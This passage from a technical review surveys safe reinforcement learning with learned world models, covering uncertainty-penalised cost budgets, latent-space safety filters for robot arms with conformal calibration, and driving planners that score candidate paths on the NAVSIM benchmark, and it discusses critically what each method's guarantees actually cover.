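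SafeDreamer appeared at a conference in 2024, and later comparisons are less favourable to it. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) found that SafeDreamer's version without run-time planning was generally worse than LAMBDA in both safety and reward. Huang and colleagues had originally found the opposite, but they had lowered LAMBDA's budget from 25.0 to 2.0 for their comparison, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) confirmed that SafeDreamer commits very few violations, but found that it gives up a lot of reward to do so. It failed to learn the tasks with the Ant and Doggo robots, which are harder to control.

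Their own method, SPOWL, replaces the fixed budget with a comparison to a cautious policy that it trains. Its planner looks for action sequences whose predicted reward and cost are both at least as good as the policy's average. SPOWL executes the planned action only if the critics' estimates of its reward and cost are also no worse than those for the policy's action. Otherwise it executes the policy's action. This is closer to a run-time check with a backup action, although the estimates for both actions come from the same learned critics and can both be wrong.

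### Adding uncertainty to the predicted cost

A cost budget offers no protection if the rollout is wrong. One answer is to charge the agent for visiting places where the model is unsure. MOPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for learning from fixed datasets, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, moved the penalty to the cost:

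inflated cost = predicted cost + κ × uncertainty

A policy's true cost is provably at most its predicted cost plus a multiple of the model's error in the states the policy visits inside the model. If the penalty is at least as large as that error everywhere, any policy that stays within budget in the model also does so in reality.

For problems with a finite number of states, they give a penalty that is large enough with high probability. It depends on *n*, the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state. For an 8 × 8 grid like the one in their experiments, assuming four actions and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the penalty is 8.9/√*n*. The agent would have to try every action in every square about 7,900 times, or about 2 million steps in all, to bring this down to 0.1. The experiment collected 15,000 steps, or about 59 for each action in each square. At that count the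 penalty is 1.2, although the error it is meant to bound cannot exceed 1.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the guaranteed penalty can rule out every policy, so in practice they use a penalty of κ/√*n*. They adjust κ after every episode, raising it if the real cost was over budget and lowering it if the cost was under. On the grid, fixed values of κ led to violations, while the adjusted κ led to none in 100 simulated worlds, although the theorem doesn't cover this result.

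For larger problems, the penalty comes from the spread of an ensemble's predictions. In a running task with a speed limit, the method broke the limit in an average of 1.7 of 100 training episodes. A model-free method with a Lagrange multiplier earned about the same reward, but it needed ten times as many steps and broke the limit in 108 episodes. In Car-Racing, where the budget is zero, the car skidded in 93 of 200 training episodes, compared with 172 for the best model-free method.

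### When a penalty is large enough

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) asked how large the penalty for failure must be for the best policy never to fail. An engineer lists the states that count as failures. They call a state irrecoverable if it isn't a failure yet but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their main assumption, similar to RECREG's, is that an irrecoverable state leads to failure within a fixed number of steps, *H**.

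Suppose that the agent receives −*C* at every step forever after a failure. An unsafe action can earn at most the maximum reward *r*_max for *H** steps, and −*C* from then on. A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid failure forever, so it is worth at least the minimum reward *r*_min at every step. With discounting, the safe action is always worth more if:

*C* > (*r*_max − *r*_min) / γ^*H** − *r*_max

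With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty *C* has to exceed 0.11 when *H** is 10 steps, 1.7 when it is 100 and 151 when it is 500. The minimum penalty grows exponentially with *H** because discounting reduces the weight of distant failures.

For a learned model, the theorem also requires that the model output, for every state and action, a set of possible next states that includes the true one, and that the agent plan for the worst of them. The theorem then guarantees a safe choice only in states where some action still has a high enough worst-case value. Far from the training data, the sets have to be so wide that there may be no such action.

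Each of these conditions is hard to meet in practice:

- Failure has to come soon. A robot that has driven too far for its battery to bring it back may keep going for thousands of steps. Extending the horizon to cover this also gives rollout errors more time to grow. Thomas and colleagues used 10 steps in their experiments.
- The model's sets have to contain the truth everywhere. The algorithm that they tested uses an ensemble, which gives no such assurance, and it averages over the ensemble's predictions instead of taking the worst. Planning for the worst had made the agent too cautious to explore.
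- The world has to be deterministic. An appendix sketches an extension to chance events, but the penalty it derives is valid only if *q*γ^*H* is greater than *p*, where *p* is the tolerated risk and *q* is the chance that a too-risky action fails within *H* steps. The same appendix notes that *q* cannot exceed *p*, so the condition is never met. The difficulty is real, because a fixed penalty barely separates a risk of 4.9% from one of 5.1%, and a slightly higher reward can reverse their order.

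In simulated running tasks, where failure mostly means falling over, the algorithm matched or beat model-free methods in reward with far fewer safety violations. It still had some violations, and the theorem does not cover its initial data collection, which uses a random policy. Larger penalties led to fewer falls and slower learning, which supports the idea behind the theorem.

### Guarantees during exploration

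Both of these methods can exceed the cost budget while the agent is still learning. ActSafe aims to stay within budget from the first episode on. It keeps a set of models consistent with the data so far, and permits only policies whose expected cost is within budget in every one of them. It first runs the permitted policies on which the models disagree most. The new data reduce the disagreement, so more policies become permissible. The agent pursues the task's reward only after this phase.

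As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy their ActSafe agent runs stays within the cost budget. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, a model with reliable error bars and at least one policy known to be safe from the start. On two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no cost during learning, while a version that relied on the model's average prediction did. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

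For camera-based tasks, As and colleagues replaced the exact statistical model with an ensemble of latent world models and allowed 200,000 steps of data collection in which safety violations did not count. They say that keeping an untrained network safe is impractical without prior knowledge. ActSafe then had far fewer violations than the other methods, but its safety guarantee no longer applied.

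Its successor, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy that comes from a simulator or old data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, check every candidate action with this rule:

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy < budget

If the inequality fails, the cautious policy acts instead. Like RECREG, the method tests whether the system could still recover after the candidate action, and it subtracts the cost the agent has already incurred. The pessimistic cost includes a penalty for the model's uncertainty. Episodes imagined in the learned model end as soon as the cautious policy would take over, so the agent learns to avoid needing it.

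Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within budget in every episode, with high probability, provided that the cautious policy is safe and the model's error bars hold. They also report safe learning on real hardware, which makes SOOPER more relevant to physical robots than simulator results alone would. However, the guarantee requires a large penalty for uncertainty. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is at least 99 times the largest single-step cost, before it is multiplied by further factors for the width of the error bars and the number of state variables. As with Ma and colleagues' penalty, this much caution may leave the agent little room to explore.

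### Planning from records alone

An agent that learns only from recorded data does no damage while learning, but it cannot correct its model by trying actions. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested planners trained this way on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Every episode ended at the first violation, so the violation rate is the share of episodes that had one.

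In Younger's model, one network estimates the distance to the nearest hazard. The planner subtracts a safety margin and allows the remainder to shrink by at most 5% per step. With a margin of 0.2 metres, a robot 0.6 metres from a hazard has 0.4 metres to spare, and must still have at least 0.38 metres after the next step.

Sampling planners can only reject sequences that break this rule, while successive convexification builds the rule into the search. It replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current plan, solves that simpler problem exactly, and repeats this around the new plan up to 40 times. Because it finds only nearby improvements, it needs a good starting point. It failed in 58% of episodes when it started from its own previous plan, and in 21% when it started from the plan of a small sampling planner. Two sampling planners with the same computing time failed in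 25%. The difference between 21% and 25% is not statistically significant, and it disappears when Younger includes all six models trained for the shortest horizon.

The safety margin mattered more than the choice between these planners. On the easier task, the combined planner's violation rate fell from 57% with no margin to 7% with a margin of half a metre, while the average return (total reward per episode) fell to 0.6 from a peak of 1.9. A larger margin is not always safer in a crowded space. On the harder task, which has more hazards, the violation rate fell from 37% to 13% at margins of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at half a metre, where the planner found no permissible plan nearby in 26% of steps.

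Every planner's predicted return was higher than its actual return, by about 2.1 at a horizon of 10 steps and 2.5 at 30. The excess was nearly the same for all planners, so model exploitation is not the obvious cause. Younger expected some overestimation because the network that estimates reward beyond the horizon learns from the better outcomes in the data.

The distance estimates were much more useful as a warning. With a margin of at least 0.1 metres and a 10-step horizon, about 0.04% of the combined planner's plans that satisfied the rule were followed by a violation within 10 steps, compared with 3% of those that broke it. Between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came after a plan that broke the rule. This approximates the recall of a run-time check, and it is high. The planners executed these plans because the study had no backup action. Whether a backup action would have helped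 depends on how early the warnings came. It also matters that 97% of the combined planner's warnings were not followed by a violation within 10 steps. Planning took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per step, which is slow for a moving robot.

### What frequent hazards show about rare ones

The easier of Younger's two tasks has eight hazard zones, each 0.2 metres in radius, in a 3-by-3-metre area. They cover about 11% of the floor, and the robot's sensors measure how close they are. A robot that drives around at random will soon enter one, so the cost network gets plenty of examples of hazard entries.

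The recorded data for the harder task contain 3,442 trajectories, of which only 329 are free of violations. If a hazard appeared in one trajectory out of 10,000, a dataset of this size would have a 71% chance of containing no example of it. Younger states that the method assumes the data contain violations.

In SafeDreamer, costs fell further when Huang and colleagues gave unsafe steps more weight in training the cost network. They attribute this to unsafe steps being rarer than safe ones. Extra weight can help a network learn from a few examples of a hazard, but it can't help if the training data contains none. Costs did not fall at all when Huang and colleagues trained the model without requiring it to reproduce its observations.

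Most of these methods learn about danger by encountering it. SafeDreamer and the methods of Ma and of Thomas all begin with a random policy, and ActSafe's camera version takes 200,000 unpenalised steps. Ma and colleagues' adjustment of κ has a further weakness when harm is rare. If the budget is above zero, every episode that stays under it makes the agent less cautious, so a long run without accidents steadily removes the protection against the first accident. Thomas and colleagues' method avoids part of the problem because an engineer can list a failure that has never happened, but the model must still predict that an action will lead to that failure.

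Weighting the cost by severity doesn't solve the problem either. If a serious collision has a cost of 1,000 and the budget is 2 per episode, a policy can average one such collision every 500 episodes and stay within the budget. Huang and colleagues measured each policy's cost over 10 episodes, which is enough to compare methods when hazards are common but would usually miss a collision this rare.

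*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a learned world model to train policies that turn camera images and instructions into the movements of a simulated robot arm. On tasks with obstacles placed as in training, 53.3% of attempts succeeded safely, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA, a competing method. In a modest test of unfamiliar hazards, with the obstacles farther from the target but still in the arm's path, the figures were 49.6% and 49.5%. The paper presents this as evidence that the learned safety carries over to new layouts, but the advantage over SafeVLA almost disappeared.

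## Safety filters for robot arms that work in a model's latent space

A cost budget limits the total harm in an episode, but a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets needs a check that stops it before the first spill. Engineers have long built such checks for collisions, where they can specify how the robot moves and where the obstacle is. Nobody has usable equations for how sweets slide out of a soft bag, so Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, computed the safety check in the latent states of a world model. Several groups have since extended this latent safety filter, mostly to handle errors in the world model.

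### From failure labels to a safety value

The calculation comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that determines from which states a system can still avoid failure. The latent version works as follows:

1. Record trajectories that include failures, and train a world model on them. For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 trajectories of random movements, 150 in which the arm lifted the bag safely and 150 in which it spilled.
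2. Label the images that show a failure, and train a classifier, *l*(*z*), on the latent states *z*. Its output is negative for a failure and positive otherwise.
3. Use reinforcement learning inside the world model to estimate a safety value, *V*(*z*), along with a backup policy that keeps this value as high as possible.
4. At run time, predict the latent state *z*′ that the proposed action leads to. If *V*(*z*′) is above a threshold, execute the action. Otherwise, execute the backup policy's action.

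The safety value satisfies this equation, where *z*′ is the predicted state after action *a*:

*V*(*z*) = min{ *l*(*z*), max over *a* of *V*(*z*′) }

Taking the minimum scores each path by its worst moment, and taking the maximum selects the best path the robot can follow from now on. A negative value therefore means that the robot will fail whatever it does.

Suppose that *l* is 1 when a vase stands upright, 0.5 when it has tipped past its balance point and −1 when it lies on the table. No action can save a vase past its balance point, so the value of the tipping state is min{0.5, −1} = −1. The classifier alone would classify that state as safe, because nothing has broken yet. While the vase is upright, the value is 1 because the arm can still withdraw. The filter blocks any push that would tip the vase.

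Nakamura and colleagues observed this difference in a simulated task, where an arm had to lift a block from between two others. In one unsafe action sequence, the classifier flagged only the last image they examined, at step 28, when the outer blocks had fallen. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

At run time, this check needs only a one-step prediction, because the safety value summarises what can happen after that step. But the filter learns that value from longer rollouts, so errors in those rollouts still affect the filter's decisions.

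The learned version also discounts the future, which makes the equation easier to solve:

*V*(*z*) = (1 − γ) *l*(*z*) + γ min{ *l*(*z*), max over *a* of *V*(*z*′) }

Discounting weakens the warning about distant failures. If the vase takes *n* steps to fall, its value at the start is 0.5 − 1.5γ^*n*. With γ = 0.98, the value becomes positive at 55 steps, which is less than four seconds at 15 decisions per second. A threshold of 0.3, which Nakamura and colleagues used on their real arm, would extend the warning to 99 steps in this example.

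### What the original filter achieved

In a simulated car task simple enough to solve exactly, the filter used images and the car's heading to flag 98.6% of the states from which a crash was unavoidable. A filter with access to the car's true position flagged 95.0% but raised fewer false alarms. The training data covered this task thoroughly. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the data, the filter became too cautious and classified a state as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. Other gaps in the data can make a filter too lenient.

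In the hardware test, the policy learned to lift the bag by its closed end from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it never learned that this grip causes spills. When the bag was open, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of the four spills with the filter lost a single sweet and the other lost 24% of the bag's contents, whereas the unfiltered policy often spilled about 85%.

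The filter did not interfere with a better policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. When a human operator held the bag by its closed end and swung it from side to side, the filter allowed the motion but slowed it, which is more useful than forbidding the grip altogether.

### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A safety value learned in a world model inherits the model's errors. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a world model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a danger zone. When a rollout steered the car into the zone, the model predicted that the car would jump back to a safe place, so a filter trained on such rollouts wrongly learns to treat the zone as safe.

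Their filter, UNISafe, appeared in 2025 and treats unfamiliarity as a kind of failure. An ensemble of networks predicts the next latent state, each as a probability distribution, and UNISafe measures how much they disagree:

uncertainty = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the average entropy of the networks' individual predictions from the entropy of their averaged prediction separates epistemic uncertainty from chance. If every network predicts the same wide spread, for instance because a wet cup may slip or hold, the two terms are equal and the uncertainty is zero. The uncertainty is high when each network confidently predicts a different outcome, because the average is then much wider than any single prediction.

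A state then counts as failed if the classifier detects a failure or if the uncertainty of the step that led to it exceeds a threshold. The rest of the calculation stays the same, so the filter also acts while the robot can still avoid unfamiliar states.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives an error bound from held-out examples without assuming a particular shape for their distribution. Given 99 held-out trajectories, the method assigns each one a score, such as the uncertainty that only 5% of its steps exceed, and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest score. If a new trajectory comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being at or below the threshold.

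UNISafe calibrates its threshold only on familiar trajectories, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar ones. This calibration therefore limits false alarms but not misses. In a car task whose training data contained no failures, UNISafe flagged 95% of unsafe states, but raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

Seo and colleagues also simulated an arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, 41% of attempts failed without a filter, 30% with the original latent safety filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the original filter, and left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 1%. UNISafe also reduced failures on a real arm playing Jenga, when the researchers replayed 50 trajectories that had made the tower collapse.

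A familiar situation does not guarantee a correct prediction. The ensemble is also separate from the world model, so it may not reflect the model's own uncertainty.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

Another approach is to let the filter adjust as the robot discovers errors. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, introduced ACoFi, which changes the threshold during operation. It estimates the safety value of an action and re-estimates it once the next observation arrives. If the original estimate was too high by more than the current margin, that counts as an error. The margin is the size that a share α_*t* of past overestimates exceeded, and α_*t* changes after every step:

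α_*t*+1 = α_*t* + λ(α − error_*t*)

Here error_*t* is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, α is the tolerated error rate, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers α_*t* by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each step without an error raises α_*t* by 0.01. In the long run, errors therefore occur in about 20% of steps, whatever the source of the data.

In a simulated driving task, a car using a filter with a fixed threshold spent an average of 140 of 1,000 steps in states with a negative safety value. ACoFi reduced this to between 20 and 54 steps, depending on α. Huriot and colleagues counted these steps using the same learned value that controls the filter, so they did not measure actual collisions. With either filter, the car reached about one goal per run, compared with six without a filter.

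Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, point out that ACoFi's two estimates can agree and both be wrong, since both come from a network trained on the world model's rollouts. After each step, their own filter instead measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder infers from the new observation. It sets a radius from past distances, again using adaptive conformal inference. For the next candidate action, the filter searches the latent states within that radius of the prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. A cap on the radius keeps the search from moving too far from realistic states.

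A test with a simulated car demonstrated the difference. The world model learned from 1,500 trajectories on a normal surface, and the test then added a slippery zone that multiplied the car's speed by 1.5. In the reported run, the car enters the zone at step 10. ACoFi's error stays at zero for several steps, and UNISafe's uncertainty stays below its threshold until the car hits the obstacle. With the new filter, the prediction error jumps when the car enters the zone, and the backup policy steers the car away in time.

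A map of UNISafe's uncertainty showed no noticeable difference between the inside and the outside of the zone. This is because the uncertainty is measured by disagreement among an ensemble of networks that receive only the latent state and the action, so when both resemble the training data, their predictions tend to agree even if the floor has changed.

Cao and Bansal also simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With only the world model's natural errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others. They then made the model's time step too long or too short, or gave it outdated observations. UNISafe then had the lowest failure rate but often stalled, because the robot kept entering states that the filter classed as unfamiliar. Their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the original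 filter. It also left more episodes incomplete, which is much less serious than breaking a vase, because the ordinary policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

The hardware test used a real arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. Its 480 runs consist of 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures, replayed under three conditions with four filters:

- Under normal conditions, all the filters prevented a significant number of the recorded failures.
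- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and the new filter prevented many.
- When the observations were ten steps old, or two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued half as many runs as the new one.

Each rescue rate is based on only 20 replays. The replays also follow recorded commands instead of a policy that reacts to the filter, so they could not reproduce the stalling seen in the simulated vase task. The new filter took 40 milliseconds per step, about twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

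### When the first error is irreversible

Error feedback can correct the filter only after the robot has acted and the outcome can be compared with the prediction. If the model's first large error is failing to predict that a vase will tip over, the filter detects the error too late to save the vase.

The slippery car was easier to protect because its first errors were harmless. It moved too far for a few steps while the obstacle was still ahead, and the filter could use those errors to make the next decision more cautious. The method therefore works when the world model's errors show up early and often, as with friction or a delayed camera, but not when a fragile object behaves normally until it breaks.

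Cao and Bansal start each run with the largest permitted radius, so the filter is cautious before it has any evidence. Accurate predictions then shrink the radius, which leaves the filter least able to handle an unexpected event after a long quiet stretch. Adaptive cost penalties similarly weaken during a run without accidents. A larger minimum radius would help, but it would also cause more unnecessary interventions.

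Even if the filter warns in time, the robot's safety still depends on the backup policy, which also learned to act in the faulty world model. Cao and Bansal describe their filter as reactive and do not claim a formal safety guarantee.

### Hazards that the encoder leaves out

All these filters rely on the encoder to keep information about the hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball in a maze, where a block appears in a different place in each episode. The encoder receives the ball's position and speed, and images that clearly show the block. Training rewards the encoder for making the next latent state predictable, which does not require it to keep information about the block.

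One test used 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same push is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A filter using the world model's latent states gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair.

Conformal prediction did not reveal the problem. Mootz and colleagues calibrated each filter on recorded hazards to pass about 2% of them, and this filter passed 1.8% overall but 15.3% of those the block caused. The overall rate stayed low because the walls caused most of the hazards. The walls never move, so knowing the ball's position is enough to avoid them.

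They compared three ways to use the safety labels:

| Use of the safety labels | Block hazards passed | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the world model's latent states | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Add them to the world model's training | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Train a separate safety encoder | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The planner also reached 72% of the goals without a filter, but 48% of all its episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block, compared with 7% with the separate encoder. This is a strong result for a small additional network, although it comes from one maze and one world model.

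The missing information also explains the refused actions. Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and looked for mixed cells, which contain both safe and hazardous cases. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject the hazardous cases in a mixed cell only by rejecting the safe ones too. With the world model's latent states, 96–97% of safe cases were in mixed cells, compared with 44–46% for the separate encoder. The trained classifiers can distinguish between cases within a cell, but not between two scenes with the same latent state.

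Error feedback cannot recover information about a hazard that the encoder discards. If neither the predicted nor the observed latent state represents the block, the distance between them does not indicate that the block is there.

### How well uncertainty tracks error

Ensemble disagreement can also fall while prediction error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of latent model used in the Dreamer family on four simulated movement tasks. They ran 50-step rollouts in the model, replayed the same actions in the simulator, and compared the body positions. When a rollout started in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing.

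The reason seems to be that the rollouts drift towards states that are common in the training data. The ensemble's predictions agree for those states, even though the real robot is in a different one. Berger and colleagues also found that these rollouts overestimated the reward, and they suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem.

UNISafe measures disagreement one step at a time, and Berger and colleagues found that disagreement is still informative over a single step. But the safety value also depends on where longer rollouts lead. If a rollout starts with a wobbling vase and drifts towards an upright one because upright vases are common in the recorded scenes, the filter learns to treat the wobble as harmless.

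Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic. They trained a larger world model on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals that need no labels:

- how much a predicted latent state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again
- how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of its calculation
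- how much predictions vary when the model starts from different random noise

On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a correlation of about 0.80 with the rollout error. That is high enough to be useful, but the sequences come from many tasks, and some tasks are harder to predict than others. A filter on one arm has to tell good predictions from bad ones within a single task, where the correlation may be weaker.

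They attribute most prediction errors to gaps in the training data and show that 50 new trajectories per task can fill many of those gaps. On ten unfamiliar tasks, the original model's rollouts were much worse than repeating the last frame. Training the model on trajectories chosen for their high warning signals made its rollouts better than that baseline and raised the planner's average score from 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.36 for training on expert data.

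The encoder was an important part of this repair. Before the extra training, it could encode an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one it had seen. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the prediction network on random trajectories, the rollouts remained poor, but retraining the encoder as well made them better than the baseline. On a real arm, however, collecting such data means deliberately executing actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly.

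In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a world model's uncertainty could detect failures in recordings of a real two-armed robot. The robot handled cables in a data centre under remote control, and the typical failure was a dropped cable. The team trained a small world model only on normal trajectories and flagged any trajectory in which the model's uncertainty exceeded a conformal threshold.

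This method flagged 95.1% of failures and correctly passed 87.9% of normal trajectories. Prediction error, the signal that worked best for Cao and Bansal, flagged only 87.5% of failures. The two results are compatible because a fumbled cable produces unfamiliar images and movements, which raise the model's uncertainty, whereas the slippery zone changed the outcome of familiar ones.

The test set had only nine failures and seven normal trajectories. Ward and colleagues repeated the calibration with 32 different splits of the normal data, which added no new failures. They scored each trajectory by its highest uncertainty, so a warning after the cable had fallen would count as a success. In one example the uncertainty rose before the drop, but they did not test whether a robot could have used the warning to prevent it.

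### What the conformal guarantees cover

The word "guarantee" appears in most of these papers, but with different meanings. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify a hazard with an image while the robot is in use. The filter then avoids latent states that are too similar to that image, using a threshold calibrated on pairs of images that the user considers alike.

| Method | Calibration data | What the guarantee limits |
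|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | Familiar trajectories | How often the filter flags familiar steps as unfamiliar |
| Ward and colleagues | Normal trajectories | False alarms on normal trajectories |
| AnySafe | Pairs of similar images | How often the similarity measure fails to match such a pair |
| ACoFi | Its own past errors | The long-run share of steps on which the learned safety value is lower than expected |
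| Cao and Bansal | Held-out trajectories and past errors | The share of steps on which the latent prediction error exceeds the radius |
| Mootz and colleagues | Recorded hazards | The probability that the filter passes a hazard like those recorded |

Only the guarantee of Mootz and colleagues directly limits how often the filter misses real hazards. The limit applies to the average over all hazards, so the filter could meet it and still let through 15.3% of those involving the block. They also calibrated on random actions, so the guarantee does not cover the actions that a planner selects. AnySafe's guarantee applies to its similarity measure, but the filter uses the same threshold for its learned safety value, on the assumption that the value's errors are small.

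All of these guarantees except ACoFi's require exchangeability, which means the new case must come from the same source as the calibration data. A safety filter can break this condition in normal operation, because once it overrides an action, the robot may enter states that never occurred in the calibration trajectories, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge.

The guarantee can also be weak. With the settings of the tomato experiment, Cao and Bansal's theorem allows the prediction error to exceed the radius on 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks over time. After 100 steps, or about seven seconds, the allowance is still 17 percentage points, which brings the limit to 62%, and this limit holds only with a probability of 75%. The rescues in the hardware test are much better evidence for the filter than the theorem is.

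## Driving planners that score candidate paths by predicted futures

Many driving planners compare dozens or hundreds of candidate paths, whereas a robot's safety filter usually judges one proposed action at a time. Each path is a series of positions for the car over the next few seconds. The planner predicts the scene that would follow from each path and scores the path for collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. The car starts along the path with the best score, and the planner repeats the process with new sensor data.

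Drive-WM, an early planner of this kind from 2023, generated video of the future under different manoeuvres and scored the images. Generating video takes too long for a moving car that has to compare hundreds of paths. WoTE, the planner in *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), therefore predicts a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above.

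### How WoTE chooses a path

WoTE makes each decision in five steps:

1. An encoder combines camera images with laser measurements of distance into a bird's-eye grid of features, which can be as small as 8 by 8 cells.
2. The planner takes 256 standard paths, found by clustering the paths of human drivers in the training data, and adjusts each one to the current scene.
3. For each path, the world model predicts the grid two seconds ahead, then uses that prediction to predict the grid four seconds ahead.
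4. A risk scorer takes the current and predicted grids and estimates how closely the path resembles human driving. It also estimates five scores between 0 and 1, for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time to collision, making progress and driving comfortably.
5. The planner combines these estimates and selects the path with the highest total:

total = 0.1 log(human likeness) + 0.5 log(no collision) + 0.5 log(on road) + log(5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort)

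(The paper prints a minus sign in front of the formula, which would select the worst path.)

This total ranks the paths but cannot rule any out. Suppose one path scores 0.5 for staying on the road and full marks for everything else, while another scores 0.2 for progress and full marks for everything else. The first path wins, by 2.14 to 2.08, although its estimated chance of staying on the road is only 50%. The planner also has no minimum score, so if all 256 paths are dangerous, it still picks the one that scores best.

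A recording shows only what followed the path the human driver took, so training the world model on recordings alone would be difficult. Li and colleagues used nuPlan, a hand-built traffic simulator, to calculate the future map and the five scores for each standard path, then trained the world model and the risk scorer on these results. The whole system takes 18.7 milliseconds per decision on an NVIDIA L20 graphics processor, compared with 17.2 milliseconds when it considers only 64 paths.

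### What NAVSIM measures

Most of the evidence for such planners comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recordings of real drives. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, designed it as a compromise between comparing a planner's path with a human driver's and running a full simulation. The planner receives the sensor data for a scene once and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along this path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is:

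no at-fault collision × drivable-area compliance × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

The collision term is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. Drivable-area compliance is 0 if the car leaves the road. The time-to-collision term is 0 if, at any moment, the car would soon hit another vehicle if it kept its current speed and heading. The progress term compares the car's progress with what a rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of the scene could safely achieve.

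A safe, comfortable path with 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 4 + 2)/12, or 0.92. A near miss on the same path reduces the score to 0.5, and a collision with a pedestrian reduces it to 0. The benchmark reports the average over about 12,000 test scenes as a percentage, so a collision term of 98.5 corresponds to about 180 scenes with an at-fault collision, or more if some of the collisions were with static objects, which carry a smaller penalty.

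Dauner and colleagues removed scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and heading. The remaining scenes are harder than average driving and include more turns. But they also removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8, mainly to exclude errors in the data. A near miss limits the score to 7/12, or 0.58, so this filter removed every scene in which the human driver had one. The test set therefore contains few of the emergencies for which a safety check matters most.

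Scores also vary by chance between training runs. When Dauner and colleagues trained TransFuser three times, its total score ranged from 83.3 to 84.4 and its collision term from 97.7 to 98.0. A gain of 0.3 in the collision term from a single training run is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

### What the predictions add

Leaderboard totals combine the effects of better encoders, better candidates and longer training. An ablation, which removes one component and tests the rest, better isolates the world model's contribution. Without path scoring, WoTE's baseline had a total of 81.0 and a collision term of 96.4. Scoring the paths from the current scene alone raised these to 83.2 and 97.1, and adding the predicted future raised them to 85.6 and 98.0. The predictions accounted for about half of the total gain and reduced collisions from about 2.9% of scenes to 2.0%.

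Another ablation by Li and colleagues is less encouraging. When the planner ranked paths only by the five scores learned from the simulator, its collision term was 96.5, hardly better than with no scoring. When it used only the estimate of human likeness, the term was 97.9. One explanation is model exploitation, which a preference for human-like paths would reduce. If so, WoTE avoids collisions largely by imitating human drivers.

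Three systems from 2026 use predicted futures in other ways:

- ActWorld-JEPA, by Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ActWorld-JEPA*, predicts a separate latent future for each of 32 candidates and uses it to correct the scores of an existing planner.
- ForeSight, by Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *See Tomorrow, Act Today*, generates eight frames of future video, and its planner produces a path from these frames and the current scene. It generates the video before choosing a path, so it cannot compare the consequences of different paths.
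- DriveFuture, by Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DriveFuture*, uses a predicted latent future to guide the generation of candidates. A separate scorer then picks one.

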